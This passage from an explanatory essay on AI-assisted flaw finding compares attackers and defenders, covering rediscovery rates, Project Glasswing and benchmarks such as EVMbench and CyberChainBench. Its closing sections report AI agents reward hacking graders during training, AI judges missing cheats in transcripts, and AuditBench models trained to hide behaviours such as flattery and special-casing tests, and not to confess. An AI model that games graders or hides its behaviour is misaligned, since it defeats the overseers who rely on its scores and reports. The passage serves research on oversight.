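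In the first case, each side has a 9.9 per cent chance of finding each flaw. In the second, the same 10 flaws are easy for both sides, which each have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, and the other 90 are hard, with a 1 per cent chance each. In the third, each side again has 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones, but the attacker's easy flaws are all hard for the defender and vice versa.

| Flaws | Attacker's expected finds with no defender | After the defender's search | Overlap |
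|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally hard | 9.9 | 8.9 | 10% |
| 10 easy for both sides, 90 hard | 9.9 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 10 easy for each side, but different ones | 9.9 | 9.7 | 2% |

Each side finds 9.9 flaws on average in every case when it searches alone, so the owner cannot judge how useful the defender's search was from only the defender's budget and success rate. The owner would also have to know how hard the *same* flaws are for the attacker to find.

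Even in the favourable case, an attacker can expect to find 1.8 flaws and has an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one. A second search by the defender reduces the expected number to 0.97. Further searches help very little, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from hard flaws, and each search finds only 1 per cent of those.

Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* that finding and fixing flaws might do more harm than good if attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones. In that case, repairing one flaw hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another, but publishing the repair shows attackers how to break into every machine whose owner hasn't installed it yet.

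Anderson describes later evidence in *Security Engineering*. Arora and others found that public disclosure made companies fix flaws faster, and that attacks rose at first but reported flaws fell over time. Ozment and Schechter found that the rate of newly disclosed flaws in the core of OpenBSD declined over six years. If the core had contained a million equally rare flaws, the rate would not have dropped so visibly. But antirez's example of a flaw that weak models miss also comes from OpenBSD, so the decline didn't mean that only trivial flaws remained.

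### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Researchers have tried to measure *rediscovery*, or how often two parties independently find the same flaw. Governments are particularly interested in this because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret can use it to spy, but leaves its own country's citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, obtained data on just over 200 exploits from a private group it calls BUSBY. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports how often others found and disclosed the flaws behind these exploits. This happened to 5.76 per cent of the group's stock in a typical year, 0.87 per cent in a typical 90 days, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

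In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how many of 2,679 records of serious flaws in four open-source programs had reports from at least two different parties. The share was 12.7 per cent overall, ranging from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, a cryptography library, to 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Some of the Chrome duplicates had turned out to be two reports from the same person or from Google's automated testing system.

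| Flaws | Rediscovered within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's private stock | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The two studies looked at different flaws. BUSBY's were useful enough for spying, and about 60 per cent were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Those in the other study were already known to the software's maintainers, so flaws that are easy to report were probably over-represented. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups also look for different flaws and use different techniques. Automated testing, for instance, often finds different flaws from those people find by reading code.

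Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is public, so Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only before then. One person connected with OpenSSL told them that this period could be as short as seven days. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but the project's records list only one as the finder. The RAND figures cover only flaws that became public, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out. If a foreign agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the figures would not include that rediscovery.

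BUSBY's stock comes closest to showing how many of an attacker's flaws defenders find, but it may still understate what defenders achieve, because a flaw they had already found and repaired could not enter the stock. In the program with 10 flaws that are easy for both sides and 90 hard ones, a defender who searches twice before the attacker starts removes about 90 per cent of what the attacker would have found. A third search then finds only 9 per cent of the attacker's remaining flaws. A study that began after the second search would therefore report a rediscovery rate of 9 per cent, almost the same as for 100 equally hard flaws, where one search removes only a tenth of the attacker's finds. A low measured rate doesn't prove that earlier audits were useless.

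Flaws reported by three or more parties better indicate which case is more realistic. If every flaw in Chrome had the same chance of being found, a rediscovery rate of 10.8 per cent would imply that about 6 per cent of the rediscovered flaws had more than one duplicate report. Herr and colleagues found about 20 per cent. For Firefox and Android, the same calculation gives expected shares of 7 and 12 per cent, but the actual figures were both around 30 per cent. One flaw in the data had 11 duplicates.

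So some flaws seem much easier to find than others, which helps a defender who searches first. But part of the pattern may arise because some flaws stayed open to duplicate reports for longer, and because a few well-known researchers can draw others to the same software. Herr and colleagues mention a run of discoveries in Microsoft's malware scanner that would have shown anyone watching where to look next.

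### Do shared models raise the overlap?

Two people who run the same tool are more likely to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues count a second find of the same flaw as rediscovery even if both people used the same fuzzer, because attackers can use widely available tools too. An auditor and an attacker who use language models may pay the same company for the same model.

In the earlier example, a program has ten flaws. Each run of an auditor's model has a 30 per cent chance of finding each of six flaws and no chance of finding the other four. If the defender and the attacker each do one run, the defender finds 30 per cent of the attacker's flaws first. If they each do ten runs, the defender finds 97 per cent of them first, and of the 5.8 flaws the attacker is expected to find, only 0.16 are ones the defender has missed. The overlap rises quickly because more runs make each of the six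 flaws almost certain to be found. In Anderson's example, ten times as many hours would raise the defender's overlap only from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

This assumes both sides use the model in the same way. Different instructions could send it to different parts of the program, and another company's model might easily find different flaws, as in the third row of the earlier table. A shared model also doesn't protect the defender from someone with a better one. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. If most of those flaws were already in Firefox 148, an audit with Opus 4.6 would have removed only a small share of the flaws an attacker with Mythos Preview could find.

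High overlap also makes delays in repair more dangerous. If the defender's model finds a flaw easily, an attacker with the same model has probably found it too, or soon will. Xiao and colleagues' agent found a smart-contract flaw four days before an attacker did, but the overlap didn't help because nobody had repaired the contract.

### A head start for selected defenders

If both sides will soon have similar models, the company that builds one first can decide who uses it first. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave early access to Mythos Preview to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and promised $4 million to open-source security groups. At Anthropic's prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, the full $100 million would pay for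 8,000 to 40,000 runs of 100 million tokens each, the limit in AISI's tests.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them in those two categories. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and published how far the resulting flaws had got:

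| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the project's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only the model had assessed the severity of 175 of the reported flaws, because some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for further checks. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that forged security certificates, which could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

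Most of the flaws the model found were real, but by late May the maintainers had patched only 14 per cent of the serious ones reported to them. Anthropic explains that most of the reports were still well within the usual 90 days before disclosure, some patches may have gone uncounted, and maintainers were already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

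Unrepaired flaws cancel most of the benefit of high overlap. In the example with 10 easy flaws, the defender's search cuts the attacker's expected finds from 9.9 to 1.8 if the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If it has repaired only 14 per cent of those flaws by the time the attacker starts, the attacker's expected finds fall only to 8.8. That is slightly better for the defender than repairing every find in a program with 100 equally hard flaws.

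The maintainers' backlog would matter less if attackers had to wait years for a comparable model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have one within 6 to 12 months. By early December, eight months after the launch, OpenAI had at least two, the Astra models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network. Those tests ran without safeguards, so they don't show when attackers could freely use that ability.

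The June announcement also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The additions brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. Giving 200 of them a head start can still protect many others who use the same software, if those others install the patches.

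Anthropic hopes that this work will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage. Whether it can depends partly on how many flaws there are. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who believed that flaws were scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them. The paper argues that modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws. If that is right, the partners can use their head start to remove most of the flaws that Mythos Preview can find, but they will have to search again when a stronger model can find others, as Mozilla did after its audit with Opus.

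## Are AI agents better at attacking than at auditing and repairing?

A head start protects only owners who can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws from 40 audits of smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at exploiting flaws, up from 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. The best scores for finding and repairing flaws were far lower.

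### How EVMbench keeps score

In detect mode, the agent reads a project's code and writes an audit report. Another language model counts how many of the flaws that human auditors found appear in the report. In patch mode, the agent edits the code, and a repair counts only if the project's tests still pass and a known exploit stops working. In exploit mode, the agent attacks working copies of the contracts on a private blockchain, and a program checks how much money it took.

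Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists the best score in each mode and the number of flaws behind it:

| Mode | Flaws | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Patch | 45 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.5% |
| Exploit | 24 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% |

(OpenAI's announcement and the paper give slightly different figures, hence 71.0 and 72.2 per cent.)

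Agents seem to attack much better than they audit, but the three modes use different sets of flaws, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The exploit set also has only 24 flaws, so the best agent's success rate on similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 86 per cent.

### One flaw or all of them

OpenAI attributes part of the difference to the agents' goals. An attacking agent can keep trying until the contract's money is gone, and it can check the balance to see whether it has succeeded. An auditing agent has no comparable signal, and sometimes stops after reporting one flaw even though its task is to report them all. With a real program, it doesn't get the kind of final "no" that the solver gave for the toy lock.

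Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reran the benchmark with 26 combinations of models and tools. Claude Opus 4.6 again did best at detection, finding 57 of the 120 flaws. Its reports would score 47.5 per cent if the job were to find every flaw, but 75 per cent if the job were to find one flaw in each project, because it found at least one in 30 of the 40 projects. For one version of GPT-5.3-Codex, the two figures were 21.7 and 50 per cent.

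An attacker would still have to turn the flaw it finds into an exploit. But some of the attacker's apparent advantage comes from having an easier task, and would remain even if both sides used the same agent.

### Is finding a flaw harder than exploiting it?

EVMbench's designers concluded from tests with hints that agents had more difficulty finding flaws than repairing or exploiting them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that hints raised success at exploitation from 63 to 96 per cent, and at repair from 39 to 94 per cent. With most of the search done for them, agents were almost as successful at repair as at exploitation.

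However, the hints revealed more than the flaw. Peng and colleagues cite results for GPT-5.2, which repaired 90.2 per cent of the flaws but scored 76.4 per cent at exploiting them when told only which mechanism was broken. It needed further hints related to the grading to reach 95.8 per cent at exploitation. So finding the flaw was the main obstacle to repairing it, but much of the difficulty of exploiting it remained after the flaw was identified.

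Peng and colleagues collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have read about them in training. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade, or 65 per cent. Five agents then attacked all 22 contracts on copies of the blockchain from just before each theft. They had six hours per contract and had to end with a profit.

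On these contracts, finding the flaw was easier than exploiting it. None of the 110 attempts at an exploit succeeded. The agents typically spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others couldn't put together the necessary sequence of loans, permissions and trades.

The detection scoring is lenient, however, because neither EVMbench nor the re-evaluation penalises false reports. An agent could raise its score by reporting every suspected flaw and leaving someone else to check them. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, a later study using EVMbench, therefore also measures what share of an agent's findings match a known flaw.

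Some of the known flaws may not be real. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) examined part of EVMbench and rejected at least four flaws that the benchmark rates as serious. One supposedly lets a trader cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the second cancellation would fail because the first erases the order's owner, and the contract can't cancel an order without one. An agent that correctly left this flaw out of its report would lose a point.

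The zero out of 110 is also out of date. Claude Mythos Preview later exploited all 12 contracts in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes a similar advance outside smart contracts. Mythos Preview was able to run commands of its choice through 21 of 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, while GPT-5.5 did so through two. Mythos Preview had occasional human hints, but its average score was almost as high without them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also concludes that the model was a big advance in exploiting flaws. None of these tests measured repair, so they don't show whether the gap between attack and repair has widened.

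### Repairing a system without breaking it

Other tests have compared attack and repair directly, with conflicting results. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws in 25 ordinary software systems, telling them which flaw to exploit or repair. Two commercial coding agents were much better at repair than at attack, while the others were about equally good at both.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, staged contests between agents. Two teams, both running Claude Sonnet 4, received identical flawed computers and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Across 23 matches, which gave 46 attempts at each job, agents repaired at least one flaw 25 times and broke in 13 times. Defence loses this lead under stricter criteria. The defender repaired a flaw and kept every service running in only 11 of the 46 cases,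 and in only 7 did it also keep the attacker out.

Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 13 break-ins and either of these stricter counts. This is weak evidence that attack and defence are equally hard, because the sample is small. The break-in rate could plausibly be between 17 and 43 per cent, and the strictest defence rate between 8 and 28 per cent. The defenders also started with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only an address.

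*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on detection, exploitation and repair using 541 real attacks on smart contracts. In the detection task, the agent receives only the contract's address and must name the type of flaw and the faulty function. In the exploitation task, it also receives the flaw type and function, and its score is the share of the real attacker's profit that it takes. In the repair task, it receives all of this plus the record of the original attack, and its repair must block that attack while still letting ordinary users' past transactions go through.

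GPT-5.5 scored 37.5 per cent at detection, 43.7 at exploitation and 23.4 at repair. A repair must keep the contract usable as well as stop the attack, since a contract that rejects every transaction is secure but useless. GPT-5.5 stopped the attack in 45 of the 94 repair cases, but ordinary transactions still worked in only 22 of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 93 of the 94 cases but preserved normal use in only one.

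The table puts the results for attack and repair side by side:

| Test | Agent | Does the agent know the flaw? | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | Codex CLI | yes | 32.5% | 90% |
| BountyBench | Claude Code | yes | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Contests | Claude Sonnet 4 | no | 28.3% | 54.3%, or 23.9% with all services running |
| EVMbench | GPT-5.3-Codex | no | 72.2% | 41.5% |
| EVMbench | GPT-5.2 | yes, plus other hints | 96% | 94% |
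| CyberChainBench | GPT-5.5 | yes | 43.7% | 23.4% |

Which side does better depends on the test, and the results show no general ratio between attack and repair. In both the contests and CyberChainBench, the repair rate fell by about half or more when repairs also had to keep the system working. Attackers don't face this requirement, since they rarely care what else their exploit breaks.

In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 also succeeded more often at exploits than at repairs for similar spending. It cost $2.39 per exploit case and $2.31 per repair case, or roughly $5.50 for each full exploit and $10 for each working repair. Multiplying its repair rate by its detection score gives a flaw about a 9 per cent chance of being both found and repaired, while an attacker starting from nothing would take about 16 per cent of the available profit. The comparison is rough because the tasks use different sets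 of contracts and a flaw that is easy to find may also be easy to exploit.

Memorisation probably raises detection scores most. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3 per cent on older attacks to 20.9 per cent on attacks from 2025 onwards, after the models' training data ended. Its exploitation score fell only from 44.9 to 38.8 per cent. The model may have read a blog post describing an old flaw, but the agent still has to write a working exploit.

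### What an extra dollar buys

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared attack and defence by cost. The attack tasks were 39 hacking challenges. The defence tasks were 31 questions about two staged attacks on a fictional company, which agents answered by searching its logs. The researchers compared each model's full results, with up to $2.10 to spend on each task, with what it had achieved by the time it had spent 80 cents:

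| Model | Hacking challenges, $0.80 to $2.10 | Log investigation, $0.80 to $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attacking agents more reliably than investigating ones. It lets an attacker recover from false starts, while an investigator that has overlooked the key record often just runs more searches. The best evidence is from DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose investigation score reached only 73.9 per cent even with a cap of $4.20.

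The results for the other two models are less convincing. Opus had little room to improve at investigation, and GPT-5.5 gained more there than at hacking. Some models also knew the answers already, since the logs and questions have been public for years. Opus earned half the points without looking at any logs. Reconstructing an attack is also a different job from auditing, so the results don't show that audits stop improving as spending increases.

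Safeguards can matter more than budget or skill. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of the hacking challenges but earned 88.4 per cent of the points for investigation. A model like this helps a defender far more than an attacker, but the attacker can switch to another model. DeepSeek v4 Flash, which anyone can download, never refused and solved 86.4 per cent of the challenges.

### Checking a suspicion

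After noticing suspicious code, an agent has to check whether an input can trigger the flaw before it has a witness. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this step in 300 runs of Qwen3.8-Flash on open-source software. Checking a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as many resources as proposing it, and checks used 73.8 per cent of the budget.

On average, a run produced 32 suspected flaws. The agent started checking 24 and abandoned 63 per cent of those checks, so it finished about nine. If the rest of the budget went on proposing flaws, these averages imply that checking used about 4 times as much of the budget per check started as proposing used per flaw, and about 10 times as much per check finished. The figure of 11.1 is therefore probably closer to the ratio for a finished check. It comes from a single model, and another language model classified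 which steps counted as checking.

Attackers also have to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and a program's owner can make that more work. Zhang and colleagues built a tool called RedHerring that adds decoys to a program. Each decoy looks like a known kind of flaw, but its dangerous code runs only under a condition that no input can satisfy. The owner can quickly prove that the condition is impossible, while an outsider would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to do so.

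For example, suppose the dangerous code runs only if someone enters a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 77. The owner got 77 by multiplying the primes 7 and 11. Any such square would also leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, but squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4, so no such number exists. Anyone can work this out for 77, but if the owner multiplies two enormous secret primes instead, nobody has published a fast way for an outsider to tell whether the condition can ever hold.

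In tests on 33 projects with five models, agents with the same budget found 38.7 to 60.4 per cent fewer real flaws when the program contained decoys. The reduction was still 37.2 per cent when the agent knew that the program might contain them. The owner's auditors can work on the original program, so a search that was equally hard for both sides becomes harder only for outsiders. Those outsiders include volunteers and bounty hunters, who would waste as much effort as the attackers.

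### Costs that only the defender bears

Once an attacker has a working exploit, the search is over. The owner still has to decide how urgent the flaw is, write a repair, test it, release it and get users to install it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* divides the defender's total cost into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of identifying possible vulnerabilities, C_V of checking them, C_I of establishing how much harm they could do, C_R of preparing repairs, and C_T of setting priorities and reviewing and releasing the repairs. An attacker also has to identify and check possible vulnerabilities and build an exploit, but doesn't need to do the work covered by C_R and C_T.

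Much of the work can fall on the people who receive the reports, as it did with Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 as security flaws. The paper assumes that an expert who costs $100 to $250 an hour needs half an hour to two hours to check each report, so checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000. An attacker with the same list could stop at the first real flaw, after about five reports, at a cost of about $250 to $2,500.

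The attacker would then need an exploit, which may cost more than the search. In an experiment with Firefox, several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, which worked only because the researchers had switched off some of the browser's protections. A defender can sometimes avoid the expense of developing an exploit, because it's often possible to repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

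*Triage* means sorting reports into real and false, urgent and minor. AI can create more of this work, but it can also reduce it, for example by removing duplicates and writing a small test that reproduces each flaw. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 with the help of such a system, built on its existing testing equipment. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers who can't afford anything similar. Under Project Glasswing, maintainers received reports faster than they could repair the flaws.

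The paper suggests that companies that rely on open-source software should pay for more than the search for flaws. They could check the findings themselves and send maintainers a tested repair with each report. The paper proposes judging such efforts by the number of accepted repairs per hour of a maintainer's time, since a scan that doubles the number of reports may not produce any more repairs.

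Finally, a repair protects only the systems that install it. The paper cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck, which identified 884 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in 2025. Attackers had begun exploiting about 29 per cent of them by the day the flaw was publicly recorded. For the other 71 per cent, at least some users had time to install a repair if one was available.

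Most smart-contract owners can't replace their code after release. Of the 541 attacked contracts in CyberChainBench, only 153 had a design that allowed it. An auditor who found a flaw in one of the other 388 after release could at best have warned users or helped move the money.

### Have losses fallen?

The audit firm zkSecurity argues in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that total losses from cryptocurrency theft haven't fallen and that attacks on smaller projects are multiplying. It cites monthly counts by the security firm PeckShield, which recorded 16 hacks in January 2026, about 40 in each of April, May and June, and a record 50 in August. If AI helped owners more than thieves, we might expect thefts to decline instead.

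The amounts stolen are harder to interpret. August's losses were $136 million, about half of July's, or $2.7 million per hack. The data company CoinGecko counted $3.63 billion in losses from January 2025 to July 2026, an average of $191 million a month. August was below that average, but a single large theft can greatly change a month's total. The two companies also seem to count differently, since PeckShield recorded about 170 hacks in the first half of 2026 alone, while CoinGecko counted 245 incidents over all 19 months.

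The break-even calculation for smart contracts predicts more frequent and smaller thefts when scanning becomes cheaper, but the counts of hacks don't show how many of the thieves used AI. They also leave out thefts that audits prevented, and a rise in the number of contracts could increase the number of hacks even if each contract had become safer. To separate these effects, researchers would need to track the share of contracts robbed each month, and compare contracts that AI agents had audited before release with similar contracts released without an AI audit.

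## What follows for the oversight of AI systems?

Many plans for overseeing AI systems rely on the hope that checking work is easier than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but anyone can check quickly. Jan Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the idea to software. People often miss bugs in a large code base, but if a second AI model points out a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

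If auditing for an exploit is as hard as discovering it, a second model that points out bugs can only partly make oversight easier. Once the model has pointed out a bug, the bug can be easy to check, however hard it was to find. But the model still has to find it, and its search may take as much work as an attacker's. If it finds nothing, the overseer's only evidence of safety is the failed search.

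### Is checking easier than producing?

Critics of the hope that checking is easier than producing argue that it generalises from problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition. For other problems, producing can be easier. A program for a 300-switch lock that never opens without a key is easy to write, but certifying that somebody else's program never opens the lock without a key is co-NP-complete. Halting is a more extreme example, because a program that stops is trivial to write, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops.

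Defenders reply that an overseer can reject a program if it can't tell whether the program is safe, and the producer can then send a simpler one. The critics answer that this works only if the producer cooperates. A hostile producer will look for a program that seems obviously safe but isn't, and the overseer's check has to hold for every input.

The defenders then reply that even if a trick fools the overseer, somebody else can point it out, and running the program will settle the matter. They cite contests in which programmers hide misbehaviour in innocent-looking code, where lay readers can recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone shows it to them. Critics object that people would rarely notice tricks that are hard to recognise even when pointed out, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such tricks don't exist. Researchers could make progress by measuring how long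 experts take to confirm flaws in programs where the answer is already known.

Much of this dispute is about two different tasks. The defenders are mostly right about checking a witness, and the critics are mostly right about certifying that no flaws exist. An owner can keep repairing the flaws that a model reports, but must eventually decide whether to trust the model when it reports none.

Checking a yes/no answer is no harder than solving the problem if the overseer has the same solver as the producer, since the overseer can ignore the producer's answer and work it out again. But checking may be just as hard. The overseer also has to know what to check for. *The Verification Horizon* argues that verification has become the harder problem for coding agents, partly because every automatic check is only a proxy for what people want.

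### Training as a search for exploits

Such proxies are central to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of tests or another AI model. If the grader has a flaw, some attempts can score well without completing the task, and training reinforces them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led the AI grader to accept wrong answers. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the output.

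Training is therefore an unintended search for exploits of the grader. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks, with more than 19.3 million attempts, or about 59,000 per run. Suppose an untrained model would find a particular cheat once in 59,000 attempts. An auditor who samples that many attempts has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. A training run can do better, because rewarding a partly successful cheat makes similar attempts more common. To search as thoroughly, the auditor might have to train a model against the grader too.

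Common flaws are much cheaper to find. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports spending $14.36 on model calls to check tasks from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. One-shot attacks also exposed exploitable graders in three newer benchmarks, including in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2 and 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1. In an existing training set, 19.4 per cent of 873 solutions passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct repair on a case the task described.

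*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a larger search, in which three leading models were told to cheat without seeing the graders' code. They found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks, including 47 of the 89 (53 per cent) in Terminal Bench 2.0. The cheaper audit found exploits in 3 per cent of tasks in version 4.1, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better graders and how much from a lighter search. The models produced about nine successful cheats for each flawed task, so blocking one could leave others open.

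Deng and colleagues tried to predict the *onset* of a known cheat, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheat. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the median onset for a model with 4 billion to within 11.3 per cent, while estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5 per cent. Knowing how often the untrained model cheated wasn't enough to predict onset, because the order of the tasks and other training choices also mattered. By choosing a better order, they could train for 96.6 per cent longer before cheating took over. But they already had to be able to recognise the cheat, so this method doesn't replace the search for unknown ones.

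### Recognising a cheat in the transcript

Auditing an attempt afterwards is much easier because the transcript, the record of what the agent did, already contains the exploit, so the auditor doesn't have to search for it. The auditor can check whether the agent edited the test files, or run its solution on tests the agent never saw. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares these checks with AI judges and finds that the best choice depends on whether the aim is to limit the errors from cheating or to find every instance of it.

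AI judges often fail when they have only the transcript. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested them on 517 transcripts, 249 of them honest. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it judged transcripts one at a time. This score averages two F1 scores, one for recognising cheats and one for recognising honest work, so it isn't the share of cheats caught. A coin toss would score about 50 per cent on an even mix of cheating and honest transcripts.

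A judge can score low without guessing. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never accused an honest transcript but missed most of the cheating. Judges also tended to excuse a cheat if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. Comparing transcripts helped, and GPT-5.2's score rose to 63 per cent when it saw them in groups. Training commonly produces several attempts at each task, so an auditor could make such comparisons with little extra work. However, the transcripts were synthetic, and the researchers had told the model that wrote them to make the cheats subtle.

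In a test for *BenchShield* (2026), a judge given the task, the transcript and the final result was right only 36.4 per cent of the time. It missed 65 per cent of the cheats and flagged 62.5 per cent of the honest attempts. To settle such cases, reviewers also used the grader's source code, which shows what kinds of cheating could affect the score, and records of whether the cheating did affect it. A transcript is complete evidence only if someone can test it against the grader.

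Overseers may not be able to detect cheating from the grader's scores alone. In experiments with small neural networks, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the grader's reward can keep rising while the share of correct answers falls. The grader accepts certain wrong answers as well as correct ones, so its scores can't distinguish them. Independent audits can, and cheating became less likely as the audits covered more of the wrong answers that the grader accepted.

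### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sometimes there is no incriminating transcript because nobody has yet seen the model misbehave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent can search for hidden behaviour in such cases. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess.

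The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools:

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| nothing | 35.5% |
| continuing raw text, with prompts by the agent | about 35% |
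| continuing raw text, with prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that revealed useful evidence often didn't help the agents. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain raw-text tool, the agents never used it. Other tools distracted them. Agents that read the conversation summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. The summaries helped them find some behaviours, but they missed others that ordinary questioning would normally have revealed. Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. One model secretly wrote programs that only produced the expected test answers.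 A tool for inspecting its internal activity picked up features related to the format of programming tests, but the agents still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but thinking of the right hypothesis is hard. This fits the original hope about checking, but it also means a good checker may never get the right claim to check. With the tool that worked best, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results, so the agent had less of the search to do itself.

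How the model was trained mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. It was 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. For that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger agent with a larger budget might do better, but behaviours that researchers train in deliberately may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely during ordinary training.

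### Can two AI systems help the overseer?

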